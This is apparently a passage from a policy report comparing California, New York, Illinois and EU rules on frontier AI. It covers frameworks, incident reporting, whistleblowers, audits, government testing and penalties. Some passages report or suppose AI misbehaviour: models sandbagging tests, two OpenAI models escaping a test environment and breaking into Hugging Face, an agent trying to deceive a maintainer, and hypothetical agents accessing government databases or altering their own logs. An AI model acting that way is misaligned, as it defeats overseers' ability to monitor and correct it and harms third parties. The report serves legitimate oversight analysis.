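The campaigning group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions to tell whether companies are following their plans. This is a fair description of the statute, and the fines do little to make up for this weakness. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer.

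A second criticism is that published information may not be useful. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's transparency "partial" because the law requires plenty of disclosure but has no way to check that anyone understands it. The analysis also faults the law for not requiring a shutdown capability or continuous testing. Its scores deserve little weight. *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), also from Stanford Law School, scored a draft of the bill in a similar way and was the unedited output of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the criteria, such as intellectual property in training data, also have little to do with catastrophic risk. But the point about understanding is a good one, because a long system card helps the public only if someone with the right expertise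 reads it critically. A government could give that job to a body like AISI.

Even expert readers can learn only a limited amount from test results. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governments now demand. For instance, a model might recognise a test and deliberately perform badly, which the Code lists as a form of deception. This problem affects stricter laws as much as disclosure requirements, because a regulator enforcing a duty to be safe would rely on many of the same tests.

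Supporters of disclosure reply that it produces the evidence a stricter law would need. If every developer publishes its methods, officials can see which tests the best companies run and later require all developers to run them. The duties are also enforceable now, because a prosecutor can show that a company broke its own framework by comparing the document with the company's conduct, without having to prove how dangerous the model was.

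This is a strong argument for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, especially if the documents reveal poor practice. The evidence will be hard to use if every company chooses its own thresholds and format. California's legislators said they wanted "standardized" reporting, yet the statute has no standard form. A new law could let the regulator set one. METR (2025) has released a sample framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that anyone may copy and adapt.

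### What developers published in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as its public summary under the Code, which suggests that a developer can satisfy several governments with one document. The framework sorts most risks into three tiers. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological one without human help.

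OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. SB 53 doesn't require a company to promise to hold back a risky model, but California can enforce the promise once it is in the company's framework. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because the framework's tiers use words such as "meaningful" and "substantial", and the final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

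The document has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is a reasonable view of the science, but it fits poorly with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. The AI Office may have received more than the public summary contains.

Some companies now keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework they use to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond the law. According to the website TensorFeed, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company with both documents can make its more ambitious promises in the one it is free to change.

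This division matters because companies have been retreating from some of those promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. A developer that drops a pledge made only in a voluntary policy doesn't breach its duty to follow the statutory framework. A law could require developers to include all their public commitments on catastrophic risk in that framework, though some would probably respond by making fewer commitments.

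The index also grades the frameworks. Its July 2026 edition used a panel of seven experts and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table compares that edition's grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B– |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C– |
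| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D– | D– |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D– |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Three developers improved, two got worse and three stayed the same. The reviewers found few numerical thresholds and weak independent oversight, and it was often unclear who could stop a release. They judged that xAI's thresholds were effectively non-binding because no procedure connected them to deployment decisions. If that is right, California might have a case against xAI even without a duty to be safe, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

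These grades are opinions commissioned by a campaigning group, and the reviewers chose their own weightings, so a one-step change between editions may mean little. The evidence ends five months after SB 53 took effect, which is too early to judge whether the law has improved anything.

The index is more reliable on who had published a framework at all. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Mistral's absence is surprising because it is French and Epoch AI lists it among the developers with a model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. But the lack of a public framework doesn't prove that Mistral broke the law. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code also doesn't always require a public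 summary, so Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

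## Requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident so narrowly that a developer might not have to report the theft of a frontier model to any of them. The EU Code of Practice covers such a theft but leaves out a warning sign that the states include. A country writing its own law can combine the states' list of reportable incidents with the EU's.

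### What developers must report, and when

The three states use the term "critical safety incident" and list the same four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

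Deception is the only one that a developer must report before anyone has come to harm.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets reporting deadlines for signatories.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
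|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

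If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The Code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a violation of fundamental rights. The deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, perhaps because a breach can spread while officials wait for the report.

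Some summaries of these rules are wrong, so a drafter should check the legal texts. Gluck, for example, says that California requires a report when losing control of a model causes loss of property, but the enacted text that AGORA reproduces mentions only death and bodily injury. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the AI Act also has a separate reporting regime for high-risk systems, with deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. The European Commission's draft guidance on that regime, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguishes it from the duty on general-purpose models.

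### A stolen model

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. The developer sells in all four places, has signed the Code, and knows of no injuries from the theft.

Only the Code sets a deadline. Its five-day tier expressly includes theft of weights, so the developer must send the AI Office an initial report by Saturday 6 March. If it files that day and the incident remains unresolved, it must send updates at least every four weeks, the first by 3 April. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

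A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, might argue that it has nothing to report yet. The Act itself defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms it lists (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

In the three states, the theft of the weights is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. The developer could know that a terrorist group had the weights and still have no duty to report under these laws.

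Under the statutes, a loss counts as catastrophic only if the model does something itself, such as evading its developer's control. Theft of the weights by a person would therefore not qualify, even though the weights could be worth more than $1 billion and the statutes count intangible property. A lawyer might be able to argue that the loss was catastrophic if the model had copied itself out of the company.

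If the developer also learns at 9 a.m. that the thieves have used the model in an attack that injured someone, every law sets a deadline.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| All three states, if death or serious injury is imminent | 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March |
| New York and Illinois | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| EU Code | Saturday 6 March |
| California | Tuesday 16 March |

These dates assume that every reporting period starts at the same moment. Suppose the developer had good reason to believe by 3 p.m. on Friday 26 February that both the theft and the injury had happened, but did not confirm them until Monday. In Illinois, the 72 hours would end at 3 p.m. on Monday, six hours after the confirmation. The text published by the New York State Senate gives two starting points and does not specify that the earlier one governs, so a developer there could argue that its deadline is Thursday.

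The Code also covers cases where a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, so the Code's deadline could move to Wednesday 3 March. California doesn't define discovery. If Friday's evidence counts as discovery, California's deadline would be Saturday 13 March. Otherwise it would stay at 16 March.

The injury could also come long after the theft. If the developer learned of the injury at 9 a.m. on Thursday 22 April, its reports would be due on 25 April in New York and Illinois and on 7 May in California. The states would then learn of the theft roughly eight to ten weeks after the developer did.

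A new law should require companies to report the theft of model weights even if no one is hurt. The reporting deadline should run from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as it does in Illinois, because a company can choose how long it takes to finish an investigation.

### The agent incidents of 2026

California's law was already in force in July 2026, when two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if it injured someone, caused more than $1 billion in damage, or involved the models deceiving OpenAI in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can leave a test environment without deceiving anyone, for example by finding an open connection.

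The Code fits better because its five-day tier includes cyberattacks. But it doesn't define how serious a breach must be, and its reporting rule doesn't specify whether a victim outside Europe counts.

In AISI's tests that month, an agent tried to trick an open-source maintainer, but the state definition covers only deception of the developer. The Code probably wouldn't have required a report either, because no harm resulted.

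The same rules would apply if an agent entered a government's computers. Suppose an agent finds a password during a routine task, opens a ministry's personnel database, reads the files and does nothing else. No state law would require a report, because nobody has been injured and the agent hasn't deceived its developer. The Code would probably require one within five days if the breach was serious. If the agent had instead caused a serious and irreversible shutdown of a power grid, the developer would have two days to report it.

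### What the definitions miss

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories only have to include near misses in their reports if they seem connected to an actual serious incident. A US federal proposal would require reports of near misses.

Near misses can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, but there may be too many to report one by one. If unsanctioned actions were as common as in AISI's July tests, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests would have about 820 to report. A quarterly summary would be more practical, with an immediate report if an agent got into someone else's system.

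The state laws cover incidents inside a company before release, and their reporting forms must ask whether an incident involved internal use. But the harm thresholds exclude most of what could go wrong in a laboratory. The wording may also leave a gap during training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but the statutes define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a model escaped 40% of the way through a run planned for 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its training would have used only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer could argue that it wasn't yet a frontier model. The Code avoids this problem because its reporting commitment covers the model's entire lifecycle.

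The states have the better rule on deception. Under their laws, if a model secretly altered the logs of its own activity during ordinary work, its developer might have to report it even if no harm followed. The Code's tiers don't include deception that causes no breach or other harm. The states' exception for tests designed to provoke deception is sensible because otherwise careful testing would generate constant reports. But a new law should also cover a model that, while acting without authorisation, deceives an outside tester or a member of the public.

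A duty to report incidents depends on the developer noticing them, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. Signatories to the Code must therefore also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes.

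### Fast reports and accurate ones

A short deadline gives officials time to warn others, but a company's first account of a breach may be wrong. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and California's form is required to ask for little more. A company can usually provide that much in 72 hours. The risk of error would be a good argument for California's 15-day deadline if the state required a detailed report.

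The state laws are weaker on follow-up reports. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, although New York's regulator can require further information through new rules. The Code requires a more detailed initial report, which covers the chain of events, the people affected and the company's response, and the developer must record what it doesn't yet know. Later reports add a root cause analysis. The best combination would be a brief notice within 72 hours, followed by the Code's updates and final report.

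Companies may also hesitate to report quickly because they fear officials will use the report against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts this will hold in practice. A statute could specify whether officials may use a report against the company that filed it.

The same article warns that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. Preserving evidence may therefore be more urgent than explaining the incident. Freshfields notes that under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A frontier law could copy this rule, with an exception for changes needed to stop continuing harm.

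### Who gets to see the reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Instead, officials will publish anonymised and aggregated information each year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential at first. A detailed report could show other attackers how to repeat a theft, and a company that expects publicity may interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as it can. But anonymity is hard to preserve when a law covers so few companies. Officials who try to protect it may publish very little, so other developers would learn little from the incident.

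The state reporting rules also don't require a developer to tell the victim. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would need to know before any legislature did. A better law would require prompt notice to anyone affected and keep the full report confidential. It would also require a public summary after a fixed period, such as 90 days, omitting any details that are still dangerous.

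Foreign governments can't count on seeing these reports. California and Illinois list the bodies that officials may share them with, such as the federal government and state agencies, and neither list includes a foreign government. New York allows its office to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include foreign governments. A country that wants to know about incidents therefore needs its own reporting duty or a sharing agreement.

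### Whistleblowers in California

If a developer hides an incident, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also bans contracts and policies that prevent such an employee from making a protected disclosure.

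California's frontier law protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report a dangerous practice even if it is legal, which matters because California doesn't impose a general duty to be safe. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. That list doesn't include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

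Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to make disclosures anonymously. They must update the whistleblower every month and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any the whistleblower has accused.

The law helps employees in court. If a company dismisses a safety researcher a week after she contacts the attorney general, she has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief during the case and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

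The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is its definition of a covered employee. A salesperson who sees an email about a concealed theft probably isn't covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which remains in force. The statute mentions only employees, although Gluck describes the protection as extending to contractors.

### Whistleblowers in New York, Illinois and the EU

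Sources disagree about whether the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. The final version has no whistleblower section, but it preserves rights under other laws, so employees keep whatever protection New York's general employment law gives them.

Illinois's frontier law largely copies California's and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of protected recipients, but it leaves out the rules on the burden of proof and legal fees. It also appears to contain a numbering mistake. The exemption from public-records requests refers to employee reports made under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might correct this, but nervous employees may be reluctant to rely on that.

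The EU relies mainly on its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and job applicants, and it makes the employer justify any action taken against them. They may report directly to the authorities and, in limited circumstances, to the public. The directive covers reports of breaches, so someone who reports a danger that the Act allows is less protected.

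The Code partly addresses this. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if that person reasonably believes the information is true. But an example of good practice is weaker than a legal ban on retaliation.

A new law should protect everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and should cover reports of serious dangers as well as breaches of the law. If a country has no frontier developer, most of the people who might raise the alarm work abroad, which makes them harder to protect. An engineer in San Francisco who contacted AISI would not be reporting to one of the recipients listed in SB 53. Britain couldn't reinstate her if she were fired, but it could accept anonymous reports and penalise companies that sell in Britain if they punish staff for contacting its authorities.

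## Adding independent audits, government testing and power to stop a model

Published frameworks and incident reports depend mostly on what developers disclose about themselves. A government that wants more oversight can require independent audits, test models itself before release, or give itself the power to stop them. Illinois has chosen audits, and the EU can order a model off its market. Government testing in Britain and the United States remains voluntary.

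### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act's framework requirements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, if a company with a frontier model first passed $500 million in revenue in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

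The act sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be public within 30 days, and both go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

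This kind of audit resembles a financial audit more than a laboratory test. The auditor looks for evidence that the company kept each promise in its framework. If the company promised three rounds of expert testing, the auditor needs the test logs and the messages in which managers approved the release, but may never need to use the model.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from transparency to verification. The act fills the gap critics found in California's law. But an auditor who checks only compliance would probably pass a developer that followed a weak plan and fail one that broke a strong plan once, so audits could strengthen developers' existing incentive to promise less.

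A drafter could reduce this problem by also asking the auditor whether the company's tests and thresholds are adequate for the risks it has identified. The auditor's answer would be a matter of judgement, so the law might require the company to publish it and respond to it, but not to follow it.

California and New York also considered requiring audits. California's SB 1047 included them, and a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing SB 53 that September. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly audit, which legislators dropped before the vote in June 2025. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit mandate Illinois's most significant departure from the California and New York laws.

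### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

An outside evaluation tests the model itself. The EU Code of Practice asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A developer can skip this if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the Code's criteria. It can also skip this if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

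The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but it is easy to abuse. A developer could offer evaluators too little time or harsh confidentiality terms, get no applicants and go ahead alone. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and allowing the exception only if all of them had turned down the work on standard terms.

A thorough evaluation also requires a version of the model with few or no safeguards, and preferably a record of the model's reasoning. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so evaluators who test only that version can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. If the model has the knowledge, it could reveal it when the safeguards fail.

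The Code is voluntary, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that relied on the exceptions too often would have to justify doing so to the AI Office.

Some companies already accept more scrutiny than the state laws require. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). None of the state laws would have required Anthropic to publish this information, which is useful to a government. But Anthropic could have declined the assessment, and Byrne's complaint about redactions shows that a company may control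 how much of an evaluator's work others can read.

### Government testing before release

Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. Britain's AISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. A White House order issued in June 2026 also left testing voluntary.

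Testing under these arrangements has found faults. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers could combine the flaws with another attack to take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI had good reason to cooperate in that case, because the flaws endangered its own customers and were quick to fix. Voluntary testing is less likely to work when the results suggest that a company should postpone a launch worth billions of dollars. The company can launch anyway and give the testers less time with its next model.

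The June 2026 directive against Anthropic exposed a different weakness. The US government had a testing body, CAISI, and had found a way to stop a model, but no public rule connected the two. By Anthropic's account, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards on the model that its parent department had restricted. Without such a rule, a company can't know what test result would keep its product on the market.

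A law that made testing compulsory would need to specify when developers must provide access, to which versions of the model, and what happens if the results are bad. One moderate design would require access 30 days before release but no formal approval. The developer could launch on day 31 unless officials had objected with written reasons. This would prevent an understaffed agency from blocking a model by failing to finish its work, but it would let through some models that nobody had tested properly.

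### The EU's power to restrict or recall

The AI Office's enforcement powers, in force since August 2026, come from four articles of the AI Act that Gao identifies. They work as a sequence:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information from a model's provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can demand access through the API or to the source code, and appoint outside experts.
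3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or disobeys an order.

The office can talk to the provider before it evaluates a model or orders a change, and the Commission can bind the provider to any promises it makes in those talks. A provider therefore usually has several chances to fix a problem before losing access to the market.

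In the enforcement made public so far, the Commission has only asked questions. Its formal requests in August included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reported, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents. It does not appear to have restricted or recalled a model, or fined a provider. Four months is too short to tell whether it is reluctant to use these powers or has not needed to.

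The office may also lack the staff to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but no power to compel anyone. A country setting up a regulator should budget for testers as well as lawyers, because officials will struggle to defend a recall in court without strong technical evidence.

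A recall removes a model from one market, but the developer can keep using it in its own offices elsewhere. A recall also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, a problem critics also raised with SB 1047's shutdown duty. The power to stop an open-weight model is therefore useful only before release.

Officials may hesitate to recall a model that hospitals and businesses use every day. They are more likely to issue narrower orders, such as ones to disable a dangerous feature or limit it to vetted customers, so a statute should list these options. None of the three state laws includes a power to stop a model. The British business committee wants such a power, and some bills before Congress would allow corrective orders.

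### Amodei's proposals

Some of the strongest proposals now come from a company the law would regulate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the release of unsafe frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. It rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

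The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises the plan:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
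- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank examiners do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh observes that the testing and capability rules together come close to a licence to train. This goes well beyond the EU's powers, which mostly concern models on the market. It would also be difficult to administer, because officials can't test a model before it is trained. They would have to rely on tests of the previous model, the planned amount of computation and the company's security. They could get better evidence by requiring tests at fixed points during training, with the power to stop the run if a test went badly.

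Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The case for one is strong after the June directive, in which the Commerce Department applied an untested legal theory to Anthropic without warning. A law could require written reasons, a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to judges who can see secret evidence.

### What a waiting period would do

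The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. It would delay progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime.

For example, suppose the older model makes a company's researchers 1.5 times as productive as they would be without AI, and the new one makes them twice as productive. During a 90-day wait, they would do the equivalent of 135 days of unaided work instead of 180. They would need about 22 days at the new speed to make up the missing 45, so the next model would arrive roughly three weeks late.

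If the new model made research three times as fast as the old one did, the same wait would delay the next model by 60 days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delay after a sudden jump in ability, when outsiders most need time to test the new model.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would delay the next model in the first example by three or four days. The Straits Times attributed the gap between this wait and Amodei's recommendation to commercial pressure. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

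A company that waits 90 days while its rivals do not wait may lose its lead, which supports Amodei's own argument that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). But the rule would be hard to enforce, since a regulator would need to know which model had written which code inside a private laboratory. It would probably work only alongside embedded evaluators or detailed usage records.

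Voluntary promises have so far taken the place of such a law. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

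### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated company is shaping the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that audits and tests are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but the makers of small, specialised models can't.

He is right about fixed costs. If audits, testing and embedded evaluators cost $30 million a year, they would take 0.06% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 6% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. A new company with no revenue would have to pay for them with its investors' money.

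However, the objection depends on whom the law covers. A law that used the existing state definitions would not cover the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly downloadable ones. That worry is reasonable, but a law broad enough to address it would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a different reason. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and a slowdown could help the company keep its lead.

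Anthropic's interest in the plan doesn't settle whether the plan is good. The waiting period and capability limits would mainly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic, because companies far behind would not have models strong enough to reach the limits. Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to duties that cost every company the same, and to any process that lets the leading companies write the technical standards. A government could address the first problem by scaling its fees to revenue and providing its own tests for free, and the second by keeping company employees off the bodies that set the standards.

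### Penalties for a company with $50 billion in revenue

New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU's limit for model providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The table shows these limits for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

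| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

A prosecutor in California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum penalty. Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up the difference, since Wilson Sonsini explains that Illinois and New York expressly bar people from suing under their frontier acts.

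If a new model would add 5% to this company's revenue, or $2.5 billion a year, skipping a promised test to launch a week earlier would bring in about $48 million more. A $1 million fine would not deter the company, even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the company expected at least a 3% chance of having to pay it. In practice, bad publicity and the loss of cautious customers add to the cost of breaking any of these laws.

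The power to stop sales can be a greater threat than the fine. If the company earned 20% of its revenue in the EU, a ban on all its models there would cost it more than the maximum fine after about 55 days. A regulator might therefore get more from a credible power to restrict a model than from a higher fine.

Anthropic proposed in June that federal penalties should depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation, according to Quartz (2026). That suits the United States, a market no leading developer can give up. A smaller country that set the same percentage might drive companies away, but it could instead charge a fixed sum for each day a breach continued. At $1 million a day, a company that ignored an order for six months would owe about $180 million, and one that obeyed within a week would owe at most $7 million.

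### Too few auditors, leaks and delay

The most practical objection to all these measures is that too few people can do the work. Experts who understand frontier models can usually earn more by building them. But the law would cover few companies. If eight developers each needed ten auditors for three months a year, the audits would require the equivalent of 20 full-time people. Illinois's start date of 2028 gives firms time to recruit them. Testing every new model would take far more people, which is a reason to begin with audits.

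Outsiders could also leak trade secrets or dangerous information, but the risk depends on what they take away with them. Auditors can read documents on the company's premises, and evaluators can test a model on the company's own servers without holding its weights. The 18,000 security issues at Anthropic suggest that developers' own systems are also a significant source of risk. The law should still require background checks and penalties for disclosure, because an evaluator who tests a model without safeguards may learn things that would help an attacker.

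Delay is a stronger objection to testing than to audits. A yearly audit reviews what a company has already done and needn't hold up a launch. If testing held up the model in the earlier example for 30 days, the company would lose about $205 million in revenue, and customers would lose a month's use of it. Testers can avoid much of that delay by starting on an early version while the developer is still running its own tests. They would then need only a short final check, unless the model had changed substantially.

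### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's ban on financial interests doesn't remove this problem if the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

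A frontier law could adopt most of the pollution-audit design. The regulator would choose the auditor and pay the fee from a levy on large developers, and a second team would recheck part of each audit. Even a small country could afford the scheme because it would cover so few companies. But compliance with a safety framework is harder to remeasure than pollution, and assigning auditors at random would achieve little if only two or three firms were qualified.

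## Matching the law to another jurisdiction's

A developer that already follows California and EU law will question why another country needs different definitions, documents and deadlines, and often the country doesn't need them. A drafter can remove many of these differences and still keep provisions that other governments' laws lack, such as audits or a power to stop a model. The table lists five tools for doing this.

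| Tool | Example | What a developer saves | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying another law's text | New York's use of California's rules on frameworks | A second framework and much of the legal analysis | The chance to correct that text's weaknesses |
| Equivalence clause | SB 53's option to follow federal rules on incident reports | A second reporting procedure | Some control over what developers report |
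| Reference to technical standards | The EU AI Act's presumption in favour of companies that follow European standards | Doubt about what officials will accept | Control of the technical detail |
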